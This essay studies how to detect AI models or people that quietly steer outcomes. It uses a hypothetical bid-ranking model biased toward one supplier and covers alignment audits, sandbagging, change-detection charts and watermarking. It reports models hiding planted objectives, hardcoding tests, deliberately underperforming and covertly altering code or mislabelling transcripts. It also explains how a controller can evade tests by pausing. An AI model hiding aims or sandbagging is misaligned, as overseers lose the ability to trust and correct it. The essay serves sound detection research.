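Red-teamers usually count an attempt as a success if it produces an output that is bad in itself, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, times how long its red-teamers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase in this time between model generations at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Timing jailbreaks is a sensible way to measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests, since anyone who reads the answer can see that the jailbreak worked.

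A tilt in the awards produces no output that is clearly wrong by itself, because each award is defensible alone. A red-teamer who read all 1,000 of a week's awards couldn't pick out the ten that A won because of the bribe.

### How many test decisions does it take?

The tilt exists only in the total, so a tester has to count wins across many contests. Suppose the office tries the model on 200 close contests and A wins 102 of them. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A fair model would give A between 86 and 114 wins in about 95% of such tests, so the office learns almost nothing from this result about whether the model is tilted.

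Statisticians plan a test by choosing its power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power against a one-point tilt, with a 5% risk of accusing a fair model, the number of decisions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 19,600

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.25 is the variance of a single contest with even odds.

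| Test decisions | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of detecting a one-point tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 19,600 | 0.36 | 80% |

With 200 decisions, the office would flag the tilted model 6% of the time and a fair model 5% of the time, so the audit would be almost no help in telling them apart.

A tester who suspects that the bias depends on a supplier's name can do far better by showing the model the same two bids twice, with the names swapped the second time. A fair model that gives consistent answers would choose the same bid both times. If the model is biased toward A's name, it would choose whichever bid carried that name in about 2% of the pairs. This corresponds to 1% of contracts, because the name changes the result only when B's name is on the better bid, which happens half the time. With 200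 pairs, the tester would have a 98% chance of seeing this at least once. Real models are less consistent, so the tester would need more pairs, though probably far fewer than 19,600. But if the engineer had tied the bias to a secret phrase instead of a name, swapping the names would not reveal it.

A red-team exercise that finds no bad outputs is weak evidence for another reason. If testers see none in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, that limit is 0.3%, which still allows about 156 bad outputs a year in an office that makes 52,000 decisions. The limit also applies only to outputs that the testers would have recognised as bad, on cases like the ones they tried. The tilted model produces no such outputs, so the testers would be right to report none, but B would still lose 520 contracts a year.

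### Harm that depends on the history

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the broader mistake of underestimating harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment, because safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They warn that finding no unacceptable responses in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. Sampling long conversations doesn't fix this if the assessors grade only the final answer.

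They attribute the neglect partly to how hard this harm is to notice. An engineer can copy a dangerous answer, inspect it and pass it to a colleague, but a user's slowly growing reliance on an assistant leaves no such clear evidence. A supportive reply may look fine to a reviewer who can't see the pattern it belongs to.

It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a harm. If someone becomes more isolated while using one, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may be using it because they are isolated. In a four-week randomised study that Li and colleagues discuss, Fang and colleagues compared types of conversation and ways of interacting with a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the study didn't randomise how much they used it, so this doesn't show that heavier use harmed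 them.

Finally, slow changes are harder to measure than single outputs. An output test usually has a clear target and a scoring procedure that anyone can repeat. To study a slow change, researchers have to choose an outcome, a period, a baseline and the amount of variation that matters. An average can hide harm to a subgroup, and checking many subgroups to find it can turn up effects that aren't real.

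All three problems arise in the purchasing office. No award stands out, A might simply have started writing better bids, and a proper measurement takes 19,600 decisions.

This position paper doesn't measure how much harm safety teams overlook. Li and colleagues sensibly insist that anyone alleging a slow harm must specify an adverse outcome and examine whether it is related to AI use, since advice is supposed to change people. They also accept that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products, so they would require more evidence for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task. That rule needs care, because the model that ranks bids has a narrow task but still decides 52,000 contracts a year.

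### When every part works

Engineers often analyse risk by starting from something that breaks. In a fault tree, they begin with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that such methods miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. Fault trees also assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. An engineer could put "unfair awards" at the top of a fault tree for the purchasing office, but would then look for a broken part and find none in the version where nobody wants the tilt.

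Carlucci and colleagues tried three alternatives on a hypothetical but typical case, an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks whether an organisation's stated plan assigns every responsibility to somebody. AI companies' published documents describe restrictions on what an agent can access and run, but don't say who keeps the policies behind them up to date. They also name someone who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody who can cut it back. The companies may have people in both roles without disclosing it.

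Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis treats an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. It can uncover ways an accident could happen even when everyone does their job. For example, a warning about an agent might sit in a queue, so that safety staff correctly order a shutdown but only after the agent has done the damage.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method deals with ordinary variation in how people work, so it is the most relevant to gradual change. Carlucci and colleagues use it to describe how a company's controls could weaken together over months. Staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the controls, and controls that should back each other up begin to miss the same problems. The agent's own code also becomes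 the standard by which people and tests judge its later code. The purchasing office creates the same kind of feedback loop when it trains the model on last year's awards.

This is a good account of how drift without a controller might happen, but not evidence that it has. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed any of these patterns in practice and that other analysts could produce different ones. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an AI or a bribed engineer that adapts to avoid detection.

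The analysis lists figures to track that a one-off test can't supply, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and an intervention.

### Looking for the aim itself

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, including hidden objectives. In principle, they could catch a model that favours A even if every award were defensible, because they might find the preference itself.

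Researchers can test auditors by training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether the auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing dozens of supposed errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors, and finally to hide its objective when questioned. The model also exploited errors it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

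Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

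We shouldn't draw strong conclusions from four teams and one model. The training data also contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting, which gave the teams something to search for. But the access problem is important, because a customer like the purchasing office normally has only the access the fourth team had. It could ask the developer for the weights and data, but the bribed engineer works for the developer.

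Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They taught some models the behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

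| Investigator's tools | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | All | 35.5% |
| Chat plus automated text completion, the best tool | All | 58.0% |
| Chat plus automated text completion | Taught from documents, weaker training against confessing | 86.6% |
| Average across all tools | Taught from conversations, stronger training against confessing | 22.2% |

In text completion, the model continues a fragment of text outside the chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. The best version used a second AI to write many varied fragments. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. That is mildly encouraging for customers without access to the weights, although some of the input-output tools need more control over the model's input than a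 chat window gives.

In one of the hidden behaviours, which resembles a tilt, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. An investigator limited to chat rarely found this. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor might similarly get the ranking model to write sample bids and look for a recurring phrase.

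However, clues often weren't enough. When a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Better investigators should make better use of clues, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, so these success rates probably understate what an audit could achieve today.

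In another respect the test is too generous, because every model had something to find and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. With a clean model, all ten would be wrong, and an auditor would have to check each one. If an auditor initially sees a 10% chance of a hidden objective and none of the guesses holds up, that estimate should fall to about 4.5% with a 58% success rate, but only to about 8% with a 22% success rate. These figures assume that the auditor checks the guesses without error and that the success rates carry over to real cases.

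### Aims that nobody planted

Results from audits of planted behaviours may not carry over to aims that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. With an unplanted aim, there is also no document describing it and nobody who knows the right answer, so even an auditor who guessed correctly might have trouble proving it.

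On the other hand, nobody would have trained the model specifically to hide an unplanted aim, though the model might learn to do so anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote down what they were doing. So it is hard to say whether unplanted aims are easier or harder to find overall than planted ones, and nobody can calculate the share that audits find without knowing how many there are.

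Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report a possible example on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. In high-stakes simulations, frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Mislabelling is quite close to quiet control, since the model still does its job and each wrong label could pass for a mistake. These were experimental scenarios, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary work.

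When the adversary is human, the right comparison is a model with a deliberately planted objective. A competent engineer would make auditing as hard as possible by training the model on example awards instead of documents, then training it not to confess. The tilt would also be faint, changing only one award in a hundred, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their models clearly showed its behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out. NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting narrowly targeted bad behaviours, such as backdoors from poisoned data, to be "especially difficult to catch".

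Detection is also getting harder in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening.

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Anthropic's reports on how its own models might contribute to a catastrophe include gradual pathways. METR (2026), reviewing the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight pathways in all, including gradual ones such as "diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D" and "decision sabotage within major governments". Most of the others, such as backdoors in code and poisoned training data, would leave a specific artifact for an investigator to find.

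Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and diffuse sandbagging spreads this thinly over many tasks. For example, an AI that could find the flaw in a proposed safety method 50% of the time might find it only 45% of the time. Each miss would look like an honest mistake, but together they would make safety research slightly worse.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) listed nine pathways, with diffuse sandbagging first, and it has remained first since. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from such sandbagging is likely to be mitigated if the cause is misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, it rates mitigation of catastrophic harm in general as only "somewhat likely", though it considers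 severe misalignment of this kind very unlikely to exist.

These reports still leave out much of quiet control. The February report's definition of sabotage risk, as quoted by METR, covers autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It would exclude a model that favoured one supplier forever without causing a catastrophe. It would also exclude drift, which doesn't require any AI to act on its own initiative. The August report covers deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rates that risk as low.

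METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but focuses on rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission. According to a secondary analysis, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR excluded indirect undermining of human control.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed the rating because of discrete, recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model that had quietly sandbagged its safety research all year would have given the company no such incident to prompt a change.

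## Why can effective control leave no trace in the data, and what exposes it?

An auditor who can't look inside a model can still study records of what it has done. At the purchasing office, the auditor might check whether supplier A's share of contracts rises when the model scores A's bids more generously. But if something is holding A's share steady, the two may look unrelated even though the generous scores keep the share up. Economists and engineers know this problem from thermostats.

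### The thermostat problem

A thermostat holds a house at 20°C by making the furnace burn more fuel on cold days than on mild ones. Someone who plotted fuel use against indoor temperature would find no relationship, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

Some simple algebra shows how complete the disguise is. Let D be the temperature the house would have without heating or cooling, U the number of degrees that heating or cooling adds, and e the small influences that the thermostat misses, such as an open door. The indoor temperature is

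T = D + U + e

The thermostat has a setpoint s, the value at which it tries to hold the temperature. It adds whatever is missing, with a small error n:

U = s − D + n

Putting the second equation into the first makes D cancel:

T = s + n + e

The indoor temperature no longer varies with the weather and is almost uncorrelated with the heating. If s stays fixed and the other three vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 degrees for D, 0.1 for n and 0.5 for e, then the only varying term U and T share is n, so their covariance is 0.1², or 0.01. The standard deviation of U is about 10 and that of T is about 0.51, so their correlation is 0.01 / (10 × 0.51), or about 0.002. The correlation between U and D is almost exactly −1.

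An analyst would need about two million independent readings to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.002 from zero. At one reading an hour, collecting them would take more than 200 years.

Anyone who can change the setpoint can control the temperature of the house. Suppose an intruder raises s from 20°C to 22°C over a year, or about 0.04 degrees a week. The temperature rises with it but varies as little within each week as before, so a monitor that checks only for stability would miss the change. Over the whole year, the correlation between heating and temperature would still be only about 0.04. Change-detection charts can detect a drift this slow if someone has recorded what the temperature should be.

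In the purchasing office, A's share of contracts is like the indoor temperature, the quality of A's bids is like the weather, and the model's favouritism is like the furnace. A model that held A's share at 51% would favour A more in weeks when A's bids were poor. The auditor would find no link between favouritism and A's share, and so might clear the model.

### An old quarrel in economics

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to judge whether governments were stabilising the economy. In 1963 John Kareken and Robert Solow objected to Milton Friedman's work on monetary policy, arguing that under a perfectly successful policy, changes in money would not be correlated with the level of economic activity.

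Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, worked this out for a simple economy. Output depends on its own previous level, on government spending one period earlier and on random shocks. The government does best by choosing spending that cancels all predictable changes in output, which leaves only the newest shock. Spending then has zero correlation with the output it affects, although it moves all the time and output would be less stable without it. The data would also show no relationship if the government never changed its spending. Peston concluded that this correlation cannot show whether a policy works.

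The problem now carries Friedman's name anyway, because Friedman later praised the US central bank by comparing it to a thermostat. In *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, he told the economist John Taylor that it was as if the bank had installed a better "thermostatic controller" in the 1990s. He repeated the comparison in the Wall Street Journal in *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003). The economist Nick Rowe then used the label "Milton Friedman's thermostat" for the general problem. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a driver move the pedal up and down to keep a constant speed on a hilly road.

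### When causes don't show up as correlations

Researchers often have to infer causes from non-experimental data. Many of their methods assume Faithfulness, which means, roughly, that if one thing causes another, the two will be correlated. More exactly, two variables should be independent only where the causal structure requires it. Researchers using such a method would take the missing correlation between fuel and temperature as evidence that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

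In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) argues that control systems routinely violate Faithfulness, because their function is to stop disturbances from having an effect. He simulated a controller that could respond about a hundred times faster than the disturbance changed, and ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds. Its output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the disturbance. (Correlations below about 0.05 in this simulation are indistinguishable from zero, so the match with the 0.002 above is a coincidence.) The controller had no sensor for the disturbance and responded only to the controlled variable, which was correlated with neither the disturbance nor the controller's output.

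When Kennaway let the setpoint vary too, the controlled variable followed it with a correlation of 0.998. This result suggests a way to find a hidden controller, even though its actions may reveal nothing. If an investigator can guess who is choosing the setpoint and find out what they wanted from month to month, the system's behaviour should closely match those goals.

Philosophers disagree about how common violations of Faithfulness are. The usual defence of the assumption comes from Peter Spirtes and colleagues, who argue that two effects cancel only if their sizes match exactly, which would have zero probability if the sizes were random. Holly Andersen replied that the sizes aren't random in living things and ecosystems, because mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium push them towards balance. Daniel Steel gave an example of deliberate balancing, in which a city improves its roads, expects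 more speeding, and hires just enough extra police to keep the number of fatal accidents where it was. The better roads still cause accidents, even though the accident figures don't change.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that violations are widespread because self-regulating systems are, but denies that this ruins causal inference. A model has to suit its time scale. Over weeks, the indoor temperature doesn't depend on the weather, so a model that leaves out the link is a good one. The more recent *When Dependence Disappears* concedes that exact cancellation may be rare, but argues that near-cancellation causes the same trouble, because nobody can tell a tiny correlation from zero in a limited sample. It adds that this can happen without a controller. If predators reduce the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological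 cycle and the relationship reverses in the next, the average over both phases can be close to zero.

The argument from random sizes is weak against quiet control, because a controller produces the cancellation on purpose and will restore it if circumstances change. Weinberger's answer is sound but also of little help to an investigator, because the model that suits a time scale of weeks leaves out the thermostat, which is what the investigator wants to find.

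### What imperfect control gives away

No real controller is perfect. The bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, in *Control and Correlation*, suggest that small errors leave some information in the data, but they aren't sure whether any technique could extract it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi shows in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) that ordinary regression can, provided the analyst includes both the outdoor temperature and the heating as explanations of the indoor temperature. On two days with the same weather, an imperfect thermostat will heat the house by slightly different amounts, and comparing such days shows how the heating affects the indoor temperature.

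With the numbers used above, this would give the analyst an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the heating with about 200 readings instead of two million.

But the analyst has to measure the disturbance almost completely. Suppose the available weather records miss a tenth of the variance in D. The thermostat still responds to that tenth, because it senses the temperature of the house. Most of the differences in heating between apparently similar days then come from weather missing from the records, and the heating has cancelled the effect of that weather on the house temperature too. The regression would put the effect of the heating at about a thousandth of its true size. Kennaway found a similar distortion in simulation when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured.

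For the purchasing office, D is the true quality of A's bids. If officials could measure that almost completely, they would hardly need a model to rank the bids.

### Pushing to see what pushes back

Investigators can get much further by disturbing the system themselves. The psychologist William Powers developed a method for this, now usually called the test for the controlled variable. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, wanted to find out what people and animals are trying to achieve without having to ask them. The test has five steps:

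1. Guess which variable the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb that variable by a known amount.
3. Work out how much it would change if nothing resisted.
4. Compare this with how much it does change.
5. If it changes much less than expected, find what is opposing the disturbance and how it senses the variable.

In the thermostat example, the disturbance D and the heating U each have a variance of about 100. If they were unrelated, the variance of the indoor temperature would be about 200. The observed variance is 0.26, about 770 times smaller, so something must be using the heating to cancel the effect of the weather.

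Powers demonstrated the test on people. Each subject watched four bars of light on a screen and held a handle that pushed two of the bars one way and the other two the opposite way, while a computer moved each bar up and down at random. The subject chose one bar and kept it still. To identify the chosen bar, Powers compared each bar's actual movement with the movement expected if the handle and the computer had acted independently. On his scale, zero means no control and negative numbers mean somebody is stabilising the bar. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs, and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

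He then covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, and the subject lost control of it. Covering the other three bars made no difference. Covering the bars is an important check because nothing can control a variable without sensing it in some way.

The correlations were close to those of the calculated thermostat and the simulated controller:

| System | Action and controlled variable | Action and disturbance |
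|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (calculated) | 0.002 | Almost −1 |
| Kennaway's simulated controller | 0.002 | −0.999 |
| Powers's practised subjects | Usually below 0.1 | Usually above 0.99 in size |

A bar the subject was ignoring could have a correlation of up to 0.8 with the handle, because the handle moved it. An observer who looked for the strongest correlation would therefore pick the wrong bar. Richard Marken's online demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, instead identifies the character a user is deliberately moving by finding the one whose movements are least correlated with the disturbance applied to it.

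To expose a controller, a disturbance has to be the right size and speed. Kennaway points out that the controller must still be able to control. If someone leaves every window open in January, the thermostat is overwhelmed and the house gets cold, just as it would with no thermostat. Very rapid disturbances also fail to reveal a controller because it can't keep up with them.

Some things resist disturbance without controlling anything. A ball in a bowl rolls back when someone stops pushing it, and a nailed plank hardly moves. But the ball stays a little out of place while the push lasts, whereas a good controller uses energy to bring the variable all or nearly all the way back. A lasting disturbance can help the investigator tell a good controller from something like the ball, but telling it from a nailed plank requires the fifth step.

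### Would it act differently in a different world?

A thermostat easily passes the test for the controlled variable, yet it has no hidden objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left only 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it should start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

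The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. The experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted the position only for the cheese. Similarly, a model might favour A for A's own sake, or because A's managers have promised it wider permissions. If the promise is the reason, the model should stop favouring A once those managers can no longer grant the permissions.

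By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the house, the thermostat would still switch it on when the house got cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most models trained by reward the same way. A trained model's policy is fixed and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the model's actions had different effects.

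In the case of the bribed engineer, the ranking model itself may not adapt, so tests on the model alone would find a fixed bias and no agent. But the engineer can adapt by retraining the model when A starts losing. Tests for control therefore have to include the people who can change the model, and run long enough for them to do it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always act in the best way for their goals and learn of every change the experimenter makes. That last assumption is a problem with a hidden controller, because telling it about a change may also reveal the test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that the method assumes some variables in the analyst's model represent what the agent wants, and that its result can depend on how the analyst diagrams essentially the same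 system. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas that paper offers a continuous scale, which seems more useful for AI models because they probably range from rigid to highly adaptive.

### Checking that the readings are real

All these tests rely on measurements that reflect the system's actual state. Stuxnet showed operators recorded readings instead of live ones. During a replay attack like that, operators would learn nothing by disturbing the system, however strongly.

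In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains that operators add random noise to the plant's controls and check that the plant responds as expected from its physics. A recording made earlier can't contain the response to the new noise, so the check can expose a replay.

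Suppose the owner of the house adds a random nudge to the heating with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Genuine temperature readings will then have a correlation of about 0.37 with the nudges, and replayed readings will have none. A hundred readings are enough to tell these apart fairly reliably. The nudges make the house's temperature slightly less steady, raising its standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.55 degrees. Halving the nudges would cut that increase to about 0.01 degrees, but the owner would need nearly four times as many readings.

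Much of the later research concerns this trade-off. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best balance between detection and control in a plant whose behaviour the operators must learn as they go. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) also judges watermarks by how quickly they detect attacks and how much they reduce performance. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the method to digitally controlled machines such as a quadrotor drone.

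A watermark exposes false readings but doesn't reveal who is steering or why. The nudges must also stay secret, because an intruder who knew them could add their effects to the recording. The purchasing office could use the same idea if it relied on the developer's reports about its awards. Officials could settle a random number of close contests each week by drawing lots, keep the number secret, and check that the reported figures reflect it.

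### Testing the purchasing office

Suppose the office has seen A win 510 contracts a week and wants to know whether something is keeping A at that number. It guesses that the controlled variable is A's weekly total. For ten weeks it adds a small bonus to B's scores, enough to move 30 contracts a week from A to B if nothing counteracts it. It then removes the bonus and watches what happens.

| What is going on | A's contracts before | During the bonus | Just after the bonus ends |
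|---|---|---|---|
| A fair model | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| A fixed bias towards A | 510 | 480 | 510 |
| A controller holding A at 51% | 510 | Falls, then returns to about 510 | Jumps to about 540, then returns to about 510 |

Chance moves the weekly total by about 16 contracts but a ten-week average by only about 5, so the office could quite easily distinguish 480 from 510. The jump to 540 would be especially informative because it would show that the controller was still pushing after the office had stopped.

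If A's total does recover, the office has to find out how. It can look for criteria on which A's bids began to score better during those ten weeks, and check whether the developer updated the model. It can then stop the developer from seeing the award figures, a test like the one Powers did with the cardboard. If the recovery stops, somebody at the developer was probably using the figures.

The office could learn something even without a bonus, because chance already disturbs A's total. A controller that brought A back to 510 every week would make the total suspiciously steady, and the office could notice this from a year of records. A more careful controller would let the weekly numbers vary and correct only the average over several months, so the office would need a longer test as well.

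### Why offices rarely run such tests

The bonus is expensive and unfair. At $50,000 a contract, it would move $15 million of work from A to B in ten weeks. A would lose that work only if nobody resisted on its behalf, so the test does most harm to a supplier with no hidden help. Procurement law might well forbid the bonus. Software that rewrote every bid in the same plain wording would be fairer, because it would treat both suppliers alike, and it could still disable a secret phrase. But it would take away at most A's extra ten contracts a week, and the office would need about 20 weeks to tell 500 contracts a week from 510 with reasonable confidence.

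The office also has to guess which variable is being controlled. In another of Powers's experiments, subjects held some relationship between the bars constant, such as the gap between the first and the fourth. Both bars then moved up and down together, so a test of each bar alone might have found no control. Powers counted 16 things that a subject could hold constant with one handle and four bars. The purchasing office has far more variables to consider. A controller might hold constant A's share of the total value, or its share of the contracts that lead to further work, while letting the office change the number of contracts.

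A controller that suspects it is being tested can stop resisting until the test is over. A bribed engineer has a reason to hide what he is doing, unlike Powers's subjects. Running small tests at random times makes hiding harder. If the engineer can't tell when a test is under way, he can stay hidden only by giving up control for as long as the tests continue.

Finally, resistance may have an innocent cause. A's sales staff might notice that they are losing and cut their prices, as a supplier should. B might not have enough workers for 30 more contracts, so the work goes back to A. Drift can also produce resistance without a controller. If managers tell officials to rank bids by hand, the officials may go back to using the model because it saves them time. The test can show that something is holding A's share in place and help to identify it, but the office would have to use contracts, access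 records and payments to establish whether anyone authorised it.

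## How soon can statistics catch a small, persistent tilt?

An office that can't afford a perturbation test can still monitor its own award figures for almost nothing, by comparing A's wins each week with the 500 that would be fair. It is hard to distinguish ten extra contracts from luck without raising a false alarm every few weeks. Factory engineers have worked on this problem for about a century, because a machine that slips slightly out of adjustment can keep making parts that each pass inspection.

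### Judging each week alone

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone companies, devised the first such chart in the 1920s. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes its rule, which is to raise an alarm the first time an observation falls outside preset limits. A common limit is three standard errors from the expected value. A's weekly share has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, or about 16 contracts, so the alarm sounds when A wins more than 547 contracts in a week.

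Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of periods until it gives an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. With a fair model, A has a 0.00135 chance of passing the limit in any week, so the office gets one false alarm in about 740 weeks, or 14 years. (The more common chart has a lower limit too, and SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives one false alarm in about 370 periods for that version.)

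A one-point tilt raises A's average by 0.63 standard errors. The limit is then 2.37 standard errors away, and A has a 0.9% chance of exceeding it each week. On average, this takes about 112 weeks, during which B loses about 1,100 contracts worth $56 million.

The wait is so long because the office ignores data from earlier weeks. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a Shewhart chart with this limit works best against a jump of six standard errors. Here that would be 95 extra contracts a week, which somebody would probably notice without a chart.

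### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that accumulates evidence, now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The user updates a running total S each period:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the period's deviation from the expected value, measured in standard errors, and k is a small allowance for luck. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas recommends setting k at half the shift the user wants to detect, which makes k 0.316 for a one-point tilt. With h at 6.8, the office gets one false alarm in about 740 weeks, the same rate as before.

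The rule is simpler when stated in contracts, where k is 5 and h is about 108. Each week the office adds A's wins above 505 to the total, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total fall below zero. If A wins 530, 498, 521 and 507 contracts in the first four weeks, the total goes to 25, 18, 34 and 36. None of those weeks would set off an alarm on a Shewhart chart. On average, the total falls by five a week if the model is fair, so it keeps returning to zero, and rises by five a week if the model is tilted.

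The statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation for the average run length. Writing b for h + 1.166, it is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k²

For a fair model, 2kb is about 5.04, and the formula gives (154 − 5.04 − 1) / 0.2, or about 740 weeks. For the tilted model, k minus the shift (−0.316) replaces k, and the formula gives (0.006 + 5.04 − 1) / 0.2, or about 20 weeks. That is less than a fifth of the Shewhart chart's delay, and it takes about as many decisions as the one-off test, which needs 19,600.

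The approximation is reliable enough for this purpose. For a shift of half a standard error on a related chart, *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) reports an average wait of 21.72 periods from the formula and 21.67 from simulation. But individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of almost 18 periods, so an office that expects to wait 20 weeks might wait five or 50.

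The next table gives the average time a CUSUM chart takes to detect tilts of different sizes. Each chart is tuned to the size of the tilt, and all have a false-alarm rate of one in 740 weeks.

| Tilt (percentage points) | Shewhart delay (weeks) | CUSUM delay (weeks) | Contracts B loses before the CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 275 | 55 | About 275 |
| 1 | 112 | 20 | About 200 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 | About 135 |

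A patient controller lasts longer before the alarm and also takes more in total. In theory the delay grows with the inverse square of the tilt, so halving the tilt should quadruple the delay. Halme and Koivunen give the shortest delay any method can achieve when false alarms are very rare, which is the natural logarithm of the false-alarm interval, divided by half the squared shift. In the table, halving the tilt multiplies the CUSUM delay by only 2.7, because the false-alarm interval of 740 weeks isn't very long. With one false alarm in a million weeks, the factor would be about 3.5.

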